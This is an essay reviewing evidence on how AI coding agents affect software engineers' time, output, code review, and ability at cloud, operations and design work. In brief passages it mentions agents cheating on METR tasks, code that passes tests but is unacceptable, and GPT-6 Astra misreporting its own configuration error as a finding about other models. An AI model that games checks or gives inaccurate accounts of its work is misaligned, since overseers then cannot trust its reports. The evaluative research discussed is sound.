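*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarizes more than 30,000 responses to a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Among respondents who develop with AI, 67 percent use it to generate code in areas they know and 61 percent use it to find and fix errors. Only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers depend on.

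Part of this difference may come from who does which work, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that AI does the coding and people keep the operations. If only 30 percent of respondents ran systems, a figure of 20 percent would mean that two-thirds of them used AI for that work, the same proportion as for familiar code. Employers may also bar AI tools from live systems, whatever the tools can do.

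Atlassian's *How AI is changing developer workflows* reports that in 2025, 76 percent of Stack Overflow's respondents did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, and 69 percent did not plan to use it for project planning. The 2026 figure concerns use rather than plans, so comparing the two years doesn't show how quickly engineers are changing their minds.

Engineers may be cautious because some of AI's work is hard to check. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 percent of the 14,304 people who answered the question said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, and 7 percent said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The engineer can check a generated function in seconds by running it on made-up orders, but she may not learn for a year whether it was right to make the reminders a separate program. If engineers delegate what they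 can check, they will delegate coding before design even if AI is equally good at both.

Stack Overflow also reports that 87 percent of respondents have some trust in AI, up from 31 percent in 2025. The 87 percent includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can check the result, so the increase probably exaggerates the change in opinion.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 52 percent of architects used AI agents at work every day, compared with 40 percent of developers. The figures don't show whether the architects used agents for design, code or something else, but they cast doubt on the idea that AI matters mainly to people who write code.

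Our World in Data, which republishes Stack Overflow's survey figures, notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. This is a particular problem for questions about AI, because 64 percent of respondents say they visit the site less for simple questions, and developers who now ask an AI everything may never see the invitation.

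JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025 for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025). It acknowledges that its own customers may have been more likely to reply, and tries to correct for this by weighting answers by location, employment, programming language and use of its products. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers wanted to hand mundane tasks to AI and stay in control of creative and complex ones. Employers may not share that preference if they find that AI does the complex work well enough. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the 2026 edition of the survey, which drew more than 15,000 professional developers, to track which agents they have adopted.

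Research by DORA, a Google program that studies how organizations deliver software, suggests that AI might make operations skills more valuable. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies the strengths of well-run organizations and the problems of struggling ones. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA similarly argued in its May 2026 report on the returns from AI that AI makes disorder worse in organizations that lack mature platforms, clear workflows and strong code reviews. If so, people who can build those platforms complement AI. But well-run organizations differ from others in many ways besides their platforms, and Google has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells cloud platforms.

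Other sponsors have also reached conclusions that suit their products. Sonar sells code-checking software, and its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* identifies checking AI's code as the new bottleneck, based on over 1,100 volunteers. The finding is plausible and fits Stack Overflow's answers on trust, but a company with a different product might have asked about a different obstacle.

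Engineers' estimates of how much AI helps them are even less stable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent in a year. The tools improved over that year, so they probably didn't become that much less useful. Atlassian may have surveyed different people, or developers may have changed what they compare AI with. An engineer who has used AI every day for two years may no longer remember how long a task took without it, so she could report smaller savings even if she saves as much time as before.

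## How engineers spend their time and what slows releases

An engineer's estimate of the hours AI saves her is hard to interpret unless we know how many hours she spent coding before using it. A tool that did all the coding and nothing else could save at most those hours. Estimates of coding time range from about 10 percent to more than 60 percent of the working week, mainly because researchers count different activities as coding.

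### How much of the week is coding

The lowest estimate comes from *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, before AI agents were common. The developers reported how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the last five working days. Meetings and other communication took about 12 percent of their time, coding 11 percent, debugging 9 percent, designing systems 6 percent and reviewing colleagues' code 5 percent. Setting up monitoring was among the activities that took the least time. In their ideal week, they would have spent 20 percent of their time on coding and 15 percent on design.

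The 11 percent covers only code for new features, because the survey listed refactoring (tidying existing code) and writing tests separately. The percentages are probably medians, since they leave 57 percent of the week for 11 activities that mostly took less time than code review. If a few people code for most of the day, the average will be higher than the median. Only 8 percent of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited gave complete answers, and a security drive at Microsoft at the time may have displaced other work.

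*Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on giving coding agents a company's own knowledge, collects several other estimates, including ones from Atlassian, JetBrains and the research firm IDC. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, provides a more recent measurement by asking participants about a regular working week.

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Share of working time |
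|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (Microsoft, 2024) | Coding new features | 11% |
| IDC (2024) | Application development | 16% |
| Atlassian (2025) | Coding | 16% |
| *Developers' Experience* (2026) | Writing code | 29% |
| *Developers' Experience* (2026) | Writing code, debugging and running tests | 53% |
| JetBrains (2025) | Coding and related work such as debugging and refactoring | Over 60% |

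The field study's figures of 29 and 53 percent come from the same people, so they differ only because of how the time was defined. The gap between 11 and 29 percent is harder to explain. Different employers and different lists of activities probably both contribute, since people who divide their time among 16 activities tend to report a smaller share for each than people who divide it among six.

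Logs from programming software show that typing is only part of coding. *Evolving with AI* (2026) describes two studies of such logs from before AI assistants. In one, developers using the Pharo programming environment spent 70 percent of their time there reading, navigating and otherwise trying to understand code. In the other, developers interacted with Microsoft's Visual Studio for a quarter of their time. A tool that only completes lines of code therefore speeds up a small part of the week. An agent that can also read the code, find a fault and run the tests could affect about half of it.

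### Whether AI moves engineers towards design

The largest natural experiment on how AI coding tools change engineers' use of time found a shift towards coding, whereas many people predict a shift towards design and coordination. When GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022, it gave free access to maintainers of popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. GitHub chose them by ranking projects with a secret formula and setting a cutoff. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compared maintainers who just made the cutoff with those who just missed it and had to pay $10 a month. Because the maintainers couldn't know the formula, which side they fell on should have been close to random.

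Over the first year, the share of eligible maintainers' activity spent on coding was 5.4 percentage points higher, a rise of 12.4 percent on the baseline. The share spent on project management was 10 points lower, a fall of 24.9 percent. The maintainers also worked in projects with fewer other people and tried more new projects and programming languages. Hoffmann et al. suggest that people who can get help from Copilot have less need to ask colleagues.

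Hoffmann and colleagues measured these changes by counting actions recorded on GitHub, not hours, though the changes are often described as shifts in working time, as in Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*. Sending code to a project counts as coding, while answering a bug report or reviewing someone else's code counts as project management. Suppose a maintainer spends 10 hours a week on each kind of work and records 40 actions of each. With Copilot, she records 50 coding actions in 9 hours and spends the spare hour on management, where she now records 44 actions. Coding has risen from 50 to 53 percent of her actions but fallen from 50 to 45 percent of her time.

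That can't be the whole explanation, because the results held when Hoffmann and colleagues used the number of actions instead of shares. But the 10-point fall in project management looks too large for Copilot alone to have caused it. Free access raised the share of maintainers with any recorded Copilot use from about 10 to 16 percent. Project management was about 40 percent of activity, so even if all of those users had stopped doing it, the average would have fallen by only about 6 points (0.16 × 40). Hoffmann and colleagues note that their records miss some use, such as through company licenses. Either many more of the eligible maintainers were using Copilot than the records show, or something else also differed between the groups.

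The study also captures little about system design, because time spent deciding how to divide up a program leaves no record on GitHub. The effects shrank to about 2.5 percent for coding and 8 percent for project management in the second year. They were similar among developers who used a company email address, which is some evidence that they apply to employees. However, those developers were working on public projects, where maintainers can often ignore requests, while employees can't skip reviews their employer requires. In 2022, Copilot only completed code, so the study can't show what happens when an agent does whole tasks.

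Later studies find that developers spend more time instructing AI and checking its work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by the evaluation organization METR in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Screen recordings of 74 tasks showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent time writing prompts, reviewing the output and waiting for it, and were idle slightly more. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the tools have improved a great deal since then.

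Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Of those surveyed, 82 percent felt they spent less time writing code. The survey asked about six tasks, including design, and engineers reported spending less time on most of them. Their work shifted from creating code to checking it. Vella and Blincoe call the new work of directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering". The survey didn't ask what share of their time each task took, so design could have become a larger share of their work even if they spent less time on it.

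Engineers who build coding agents have moved further from writing code by hand than other engineers. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) had written no code by hand for six months but had submitted more than 100,000 lines. Participants said they now put more of their effort into reviewing code and evaluating how agents behave. They are unusually committed users, so other engineers may be heading the same way, or this way of working may only suit people who make these tools.

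Some of the time that agents free up goes into building more. Engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of spending on coding agents, said they often used agents for unfamiliar code, experiments and tasks they would otherwise have put off. In the same study, 21 percent mentioned the cost of prompting and steering the agent, and 18 percent mentioned the cost of checking its output. None of these studies measured hours spent on design before and after agents arrived, so the predicted move towards design is possible but unproven.

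### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

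The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing developers who started using AI with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimates come from this equation:

ln(pull requests) = developer effect + month effect + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × ln(1 + AI-written lines so far) + error

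Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer used an AI coding tool. Like the city and month effects in Westby and colleagues' equation, the developer and month effects remove lasting differences and shared changes. β₁ is the jump when a developer starts using AI, and β₂ measures how output rises with accumulated use. At the usage levels of April 2026, the jump adds 0.11 and accumulated use adds 0.27:

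e^(0.11 + 0.27) = e^0.38 = 1.46

AI use was therefore associated with about 46 percent more pull requests. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among users and non-users alike. It could reflect AI use missing from the records, AI reviewers that served everyone, or something unrelated to AI. He et al. estimate the total effect of AI at between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, but even the lower figure is uncertain. Productive developers write more AI-assisted lines, so part of β₂ may reflect the effect of output on AI use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18 percent, and one of those estimates could be due to chance.

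He et al. found no sign that engineers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet targets, as the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also produced proportionally more new features and bug fixes, though the extra bug fixes aren't clearly good news, since some of the bugs may have been in the new AI-written code.

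The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers. Managers had the largest proportional gain, about 86 percent, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. This resembles the shift that Hoffmann and colleagues found, here within a company that used agents. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so a firm with mostly old code should expect a smaller gain.

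Code review couldn't keep up. The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Much of the work moved to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with written comments | 39 | 21 |
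| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

Humans approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others of similar size to get from the first human review to completion.

Waiting times followed the same pattern. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours, and that threshold fell in early 2026. But among pull requests that got written human comments, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. The company caught up by sending fewer changes to people for detailed review.

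Despite the lighter review, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes didn't rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, that count includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing a change, and the company's records didn't cover outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to change in two years. In the payment reminders example, the alarm went off three months after release, and the engineer repaired the program instead of undoing a change, so the fault wouldn't have counted as a revert.

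He and colleagues consider their case close to a best case for AI, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too, though less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8 points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request, so the decline in detailed review isn't limited to code with visible signs of AI use.

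### More code, slightly more releases

He and colleagues tracked code until it was merged into the main program, but users benefit only when a company releases it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks code beyond that point, using GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who hadn't, using the second developer's activity from exactly a year earlier. The earlier data reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI without the researchers knowing, but any other difference between 2024 and 2025 could then look like an effect of AI.

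The table gives the percentage change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program, usually numbered.

| Stage | Autocomplete (%) | Supervised agents (%) | Autonomous agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
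| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

The headline figures of 180 percent more coding activity and 30 percent more releases are the sums of the estimates in the commits row and the releases row. The autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its commits by 180 percent. In each of the first two columns, though, releases increased less than commits.

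Some of the increase in commits may not be due to AI, because people often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, which isn't an AI tool, and found that developers who adopted it made 23 percent more commits in the long run. The effect of supervised agents was nearly five times as large, so such timing can explain only a small part of it.

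The estimate for releases is weaker than the others. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues needed developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users had. The calculation leaves out the rest, including anyone who published a first program because AI made it possible. Among the developers included, Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while users of OpenAI's Codex showed almost no change.

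### What could explain the gap

Demirer and colleagues argue that people are the bottleneck. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code and deciding how to put it together. They estimate how easily extra code can replace that effort at 0.25, where values below 1 mean that the two are complements. If that is right, more code is of limited use without more human effort, which limits the overall gain from faster coding. But they chose the value that best fits the autocomplete figures. The model also assumes a human bottleneck at every stage, so it can't show whether reviewing, testing, deployment or deciding what to build is the slow part. They call the exercise suggestive.

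The evidence for a bottleneck is strongest in code review, where He and colleagues observed the queue directly. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, estimates that review takes 10 to 15 percent of working hours in large organizations and argues that AI agents should take it over. The company that He and colleagues studied has partly handed review to agents, which suggests that review will stay a bottleneck only as long as employers insist that people do it. But review can't fully explain slow releases, because the effect of supervised agents in the table falls from 65 percent for pull requests to 20 percent for releases, and developers often review code before that last step.

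Testing and deployment come next, but neither study measured how long they took. A payment reminder that passes its tests still needs a trial on a few customers, and an AI tool can't shorten a week of watching for complaints. That is a good reason to expect delays, but the GitHub records don't show whether these delays grew. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, so part of the gap may close with time.

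The gap may also arise because many projects release new versions on a schedule. If a team releases every month and AI doubles the number of changes it makes, each release contains twice as many changes, but the number of releases stays the same. Demirer and colleagues don't report the size of releases, so their figures can't rule this out.

Product decisions could also hold back releases. An engineer can build three versions of the payment reminder in a day, but she still has to wait for the finance manager to choose one. Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues have data on meetings or decisions, so this explanation is untested. More code from colleagues who aren't engineers can also add to engineers' work. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found engineers helping co-workers finish programs the co-workers had partly built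 with AI.

Weak demand is the remaining possibility, and app store data provide some evidence on it. Developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline. But total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

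Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. The extra apps may be worse, because AI helps people publish programs without the testing and improvement that would make them worth using. Or the apps may be just as good, but users have limited attention and find new apps through the same crowded search pages. More engineers who can test and improve software would help only if the first explanation is right.

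App stores are also a poor guide to most software engineering jobs, because they leave out the programs companies build for their own staff or sell to other businesses. Those programs often have users waiting for them, like the finance manager who was waiting for the payment reminders. At the company that He and colleagues studied, which sells to other businesses, developers completed about twice as many pull requests for new features at April 2026 levels of AI use. The study didn't measure whether customers used the new features.

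## How well AI designs, deploys and operates software

Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopt AI tools write far more code but publish only slightly more releases. The steps between writing code and releasing it could be slow because AI can't do them, or because people still insist on doing them. Only the first explanation would support the belief that AI can't do design and cloud work. Giving AI systems the work and scoring the results would test this directly, but coding is much easier to test this way than the rest of an engineer's job.

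### How long a task an AI agent can finish

The best-known measure of what an AI agent can do alone is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the agent has a given chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, and an agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

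For most of the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task, checks for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 27 hours and k is 1. The agent would complete half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, 80 percent of those that take 6.75 hours and 25 percent of those that take 81 hours. So an agent with a horizon of more than three working days would still fail about one in five tasks that take a person most of a working day.

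*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Another year of doubling at that rate would bring the horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

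The trend is more certain than the number of hours. METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models, and by May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the older set, in which 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR revised the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

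In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR's human times were off by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure between about 12 and 62 hours.

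Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also isn't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

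### Why real work goes worse than the tests

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. In the payment reminders example, writing the function that finds overdue invoices would be this kind of task if the agent had a full specification. Deciding whether a customer who returned half an order should get a reminder would not, because the answer depends on conversations that the agent was not part of.

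An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who wants to hand over work of that length has to find out which tasks fall in which group.

AI-written code can pass automatic checks and still be unacceptable. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A short article, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), gives an example from SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. Maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests, because of poor quality or broken project conventions. Teams use conventions to keep a design intact as many people change the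 code, so breaking them is a failure close to system design.

Evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post that measures how the company's coding agents are changing its AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of research tasks that the agents completed without human help, shown in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows come from drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

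| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50 percent success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80 percent success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 percent horizon for real research tasks is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and it doubled in about five months. Reliability hardly improved. The 80 percent figures come from extending the curve from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes, so they could be well off, but separate data support the same conclusion.

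*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with a forecast that AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success by September. Naam calculates that the forecast is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios overstate how far the company figures are from METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, and METR's 27 hours is for 50 percent success. When Naam compares the same models, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 33.

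Even 33 is a large gap, but some of it may have little to do with ability. Researchers write vaguer instructions than METR does, and some of what they ask for may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold down the completion rate even as the agents improve. Still, an engineer's work at an online shop is more like these research tasks than METR's, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how much she could hand over unsupervised.

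### Setting up cloud services

Cloud configuration is the easiest part of the non-coding work to test, because much of it is writing files. IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, contains 458 requests for setups on Amazon's cloud. A request might be for a database that only one server can reach. The model being tested answers in Terraform, a language for describing cloud services.

Scoring has two steps. Terraform first checks whether it could build what the file describes. A second program then compares the plan with rules that a person wrote for that request, such as a rule that the database must not be open to the internet, so a valid file fails if it would build the wrong thing.

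GPT-4 passed 19 percent of the requests, compared with about 87 percent on a common test of short programs. In 2024, that gap made it seem reasonable to think cloud work would be sheltered from AI. But GPT-4 had to get the file right from memory, and agents can now run commands, read the error messages and try again, so the score is out of date.

Terminal-Bench is a more current test of some of the same skills. Each task gives an agent the command line of a small, isolated computer, and a program checks the computer's state when the agent finishes. One task in an early version was to set up a server that publishes files on a web page whenever a user uploads them. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9 percent on version 4.0, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3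 percent. The tasks cover much more than server setup, so these scores don't measure cloud skills specifically. They do show that agents can handle long sequences of commands and that the newer OpenAI model scored about 20 points higher than the older one.

These tests show no sign of a lasting barrier. A computer can check a configuration file in seconds, so writing these files is well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

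The checks cover only what somebody thought to check, though. If an agent sets up the payment reminders and lets the program read the whole customer database, the reminders could go out and every test could pass even though the program can now read card numbers. Tests on an isolated computer also leave out the monthly bill and the other teams' services that share the same account. An engineer who has worked at the shop for years knows about both, but whether an agent would handle them correctly depends largely on whether anyone tells it about them.

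### Diagnosing and repairing a live system

Researchers test operations skills by deliberately breaking a running system. AIOpsLab, which Microsoft and several universities published in 2025, runs a demonstration hotel-booking site or social network as a set of microservices on Kubernetes, sends it artificial traffic and then introduces a fault, such as removing a program's permission to use its own database. The agent can read logs and measurements and type commands.

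The test has four levels: noticing that something is wrong, finding which service is at fault, explaining the cause, and repairing it. For repairs, the scoring program checks the whole system, not just the broken part, so an agent that restores bookings by disabling payments gets no credit.

The best agent in the original paper solved about 59 percent of the problems. IBM's ITBench, from the same year, has harder scenarios, and agents resolved 13.8 percent of those that involved keeping a service reliable. SREGym is a later project of the same type. The 2025 scores come from models that could finish coding tasks of an hour or two at most, so they are weak evidence of what models with 27-hour horizons can do. The type of work also matters for the comparison. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem, which is much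 like repairing an outage.

A live failure differs from these tests mainly in how it starts. In the tests, researchers have usually introduced a fault, and the agent knows to look for one. The renamed field that silently stopped the payment reminders was discovered only because the engineer had set an alarm. An agent that could read the records from before and after the change would probably find the renamed field quickly. Foreseeing the need for an alarm three months earlier takes a different skill, as does deciding whether to send the missing reminders late.

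OpenAI's internal data show AI agents doing better at one kind of operations work than at one kind of coding, contrary to the usual assumption. EconoTimes reports that the agents succeeded on an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching a long job on many computers and catching problems. It reports a 25 percent success rate on tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the same contrast as agents stumbling on core software engineering.

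These figures come from only one company, and the tasks may not be equally long. Checking on a run might take a person ten minutes, while a change to serving code might take days. Serving code must also stay fast under heavy load, so writing it involves a good deal of system design. Even so, agents at OpenAI seem to do some infrastructure work well and some badly, which doesn't fit a simple division in which AI writes the code and people look after the infrastructure.

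Reports from companies that use agents on live incidents are harder to evaluate. When Amazon announced its AWS DevOps Agent in December 2025, it estimated that the agent had identified the cause of more than 86 percent of the internal problems it had handled. Amazon sells the agent, and its estimate covers diagnoses, not repairs. In 2024, engineers at Meta reported that an earlier system had put the responsible code change among its top five candidates in 42 percent of past investigations. Such a list saves an engineer time, but she still has to find the right change. Neither figure is reported alongside the share of cases in which people found the cause as quickly without help.

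### Choosing a design

Tests of system design are much rarer and less direct. One of the closest is part of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI released in February 2025. It uses real freelance jobs for which several people proposed fixes and a manager chose one. The model reads the proposals and scores if it picks the one the manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, matched the manager in about 45 percent of cases and solved about 26 percent of the benchmark's coding jobs.

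Choosing from a few proposals is easier than coming up with one, so the two figures don't show that models design better than they code. The scoring also counts every proposal except the manager's choice as wrong, even if another would have worked just as well.

METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and according to Newsroom America, the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Designing a good test resembles designing a system in some ways, because the designer has to decide what matters and foresee how things could go wrong. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs from human colleagues the same researchers would have found useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving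 on tasks that are hard to score.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as planning a research project and designing a graphic. They graded the results by the standards that apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and her colleagues would have rejected or revised every result. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

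One of the mistakes occurred in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. A system designer would make the same error by giving a service too little memory and blaming the customers' requests.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Again, none of the six met the standard, although two of them lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This is the strongest evidence that high test scores don't yet amount to doing a job unaided, but the tasks come from a research organization, not a software team. The set of tasks also gets harder for AI over time, because Epoch removes those that AI has mastered, so AI will always seem to fall short. For example, Hong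 and colleagues dropped a basic charting task, which Epoch then partly automated, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

### Why design is hard to score

At first, the payment reminder code sends the same emails whether it is part of the order program or separate from it. The drawbacks of either choice may take months to appear. By then many other things have changed, and nobody can go back and try the other design under the same conditions.

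The request also leaves out most of what determines the right answer. The finance manager asked for reminders but didn't mention that the shop plans to open in three more countries, or that only one person knows how the order program works. A human designer asks about these things or hears about them from colleagues. An examiner who writes them all into the task has already done the hardest part of the work, but if the examiner leaves them out, a model may lose points for a sensible assumption that turns out to be wrong.

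A system design problem usually has several acceptable solutions, so evaluators can't grade a design against a single answer. They can use a list of requirements, as Epoch does, or ask experienced engineers to compare two proposals without knowing who wrote them. Both methods take a lot of expert time, and experts disagree about architecture.

These difficulties affect training models as well as measuring them. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This is a reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at design than at coding, but a weaker one than it seems, because large parts of design can produce quick feedback. A program can test whether the reminders survive a crash by stopping them after every step, restarting them and counting the duplicate and missing emails. Simulated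 traffic shows how a design copes with 20 million customers, and the provider's price list gives a good idea of the cost. An examiner could shorten the months of waiting by giving an agent a year's worth of change requests one after another and measuring how much each change costs to make.

Choosing what the system should be good at is harder to handle this way. Tests can show how often a design sends duplicate reminders or misses some, but only the shop's staff know which problem matters less to them. An agent can ask them, but few coding tests measure its ability to ask the right question.

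The evidence on design is therefore thin. It suggests that the newest models are worse at open-ended judgment than at well-defined work, but it comes mostly from research tasks. It doesn't show that AI can't design software, because a shortage of good tests is not evidence of how well models design.

### When AI could do the work but doesn't

Few of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey use AI to run live software. This may be because the models do it badly, but it may also be because nobody has connected them to the monitoring system or because the developers' companies forbid it.

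Lack of access is easy to mistake for lack of ability. An agent that can read the reminder program but not the invoice database can't discover that a field's name has changed. It will probably suggest something plausible but wrong, and the engineer will conclude that it is bad at diagnosis. Letting it read the database might change the result. The same is true of people, as in METR's comparison with new hires, because a skilled engineer on her first day also does worse than a colleague who knows the system.

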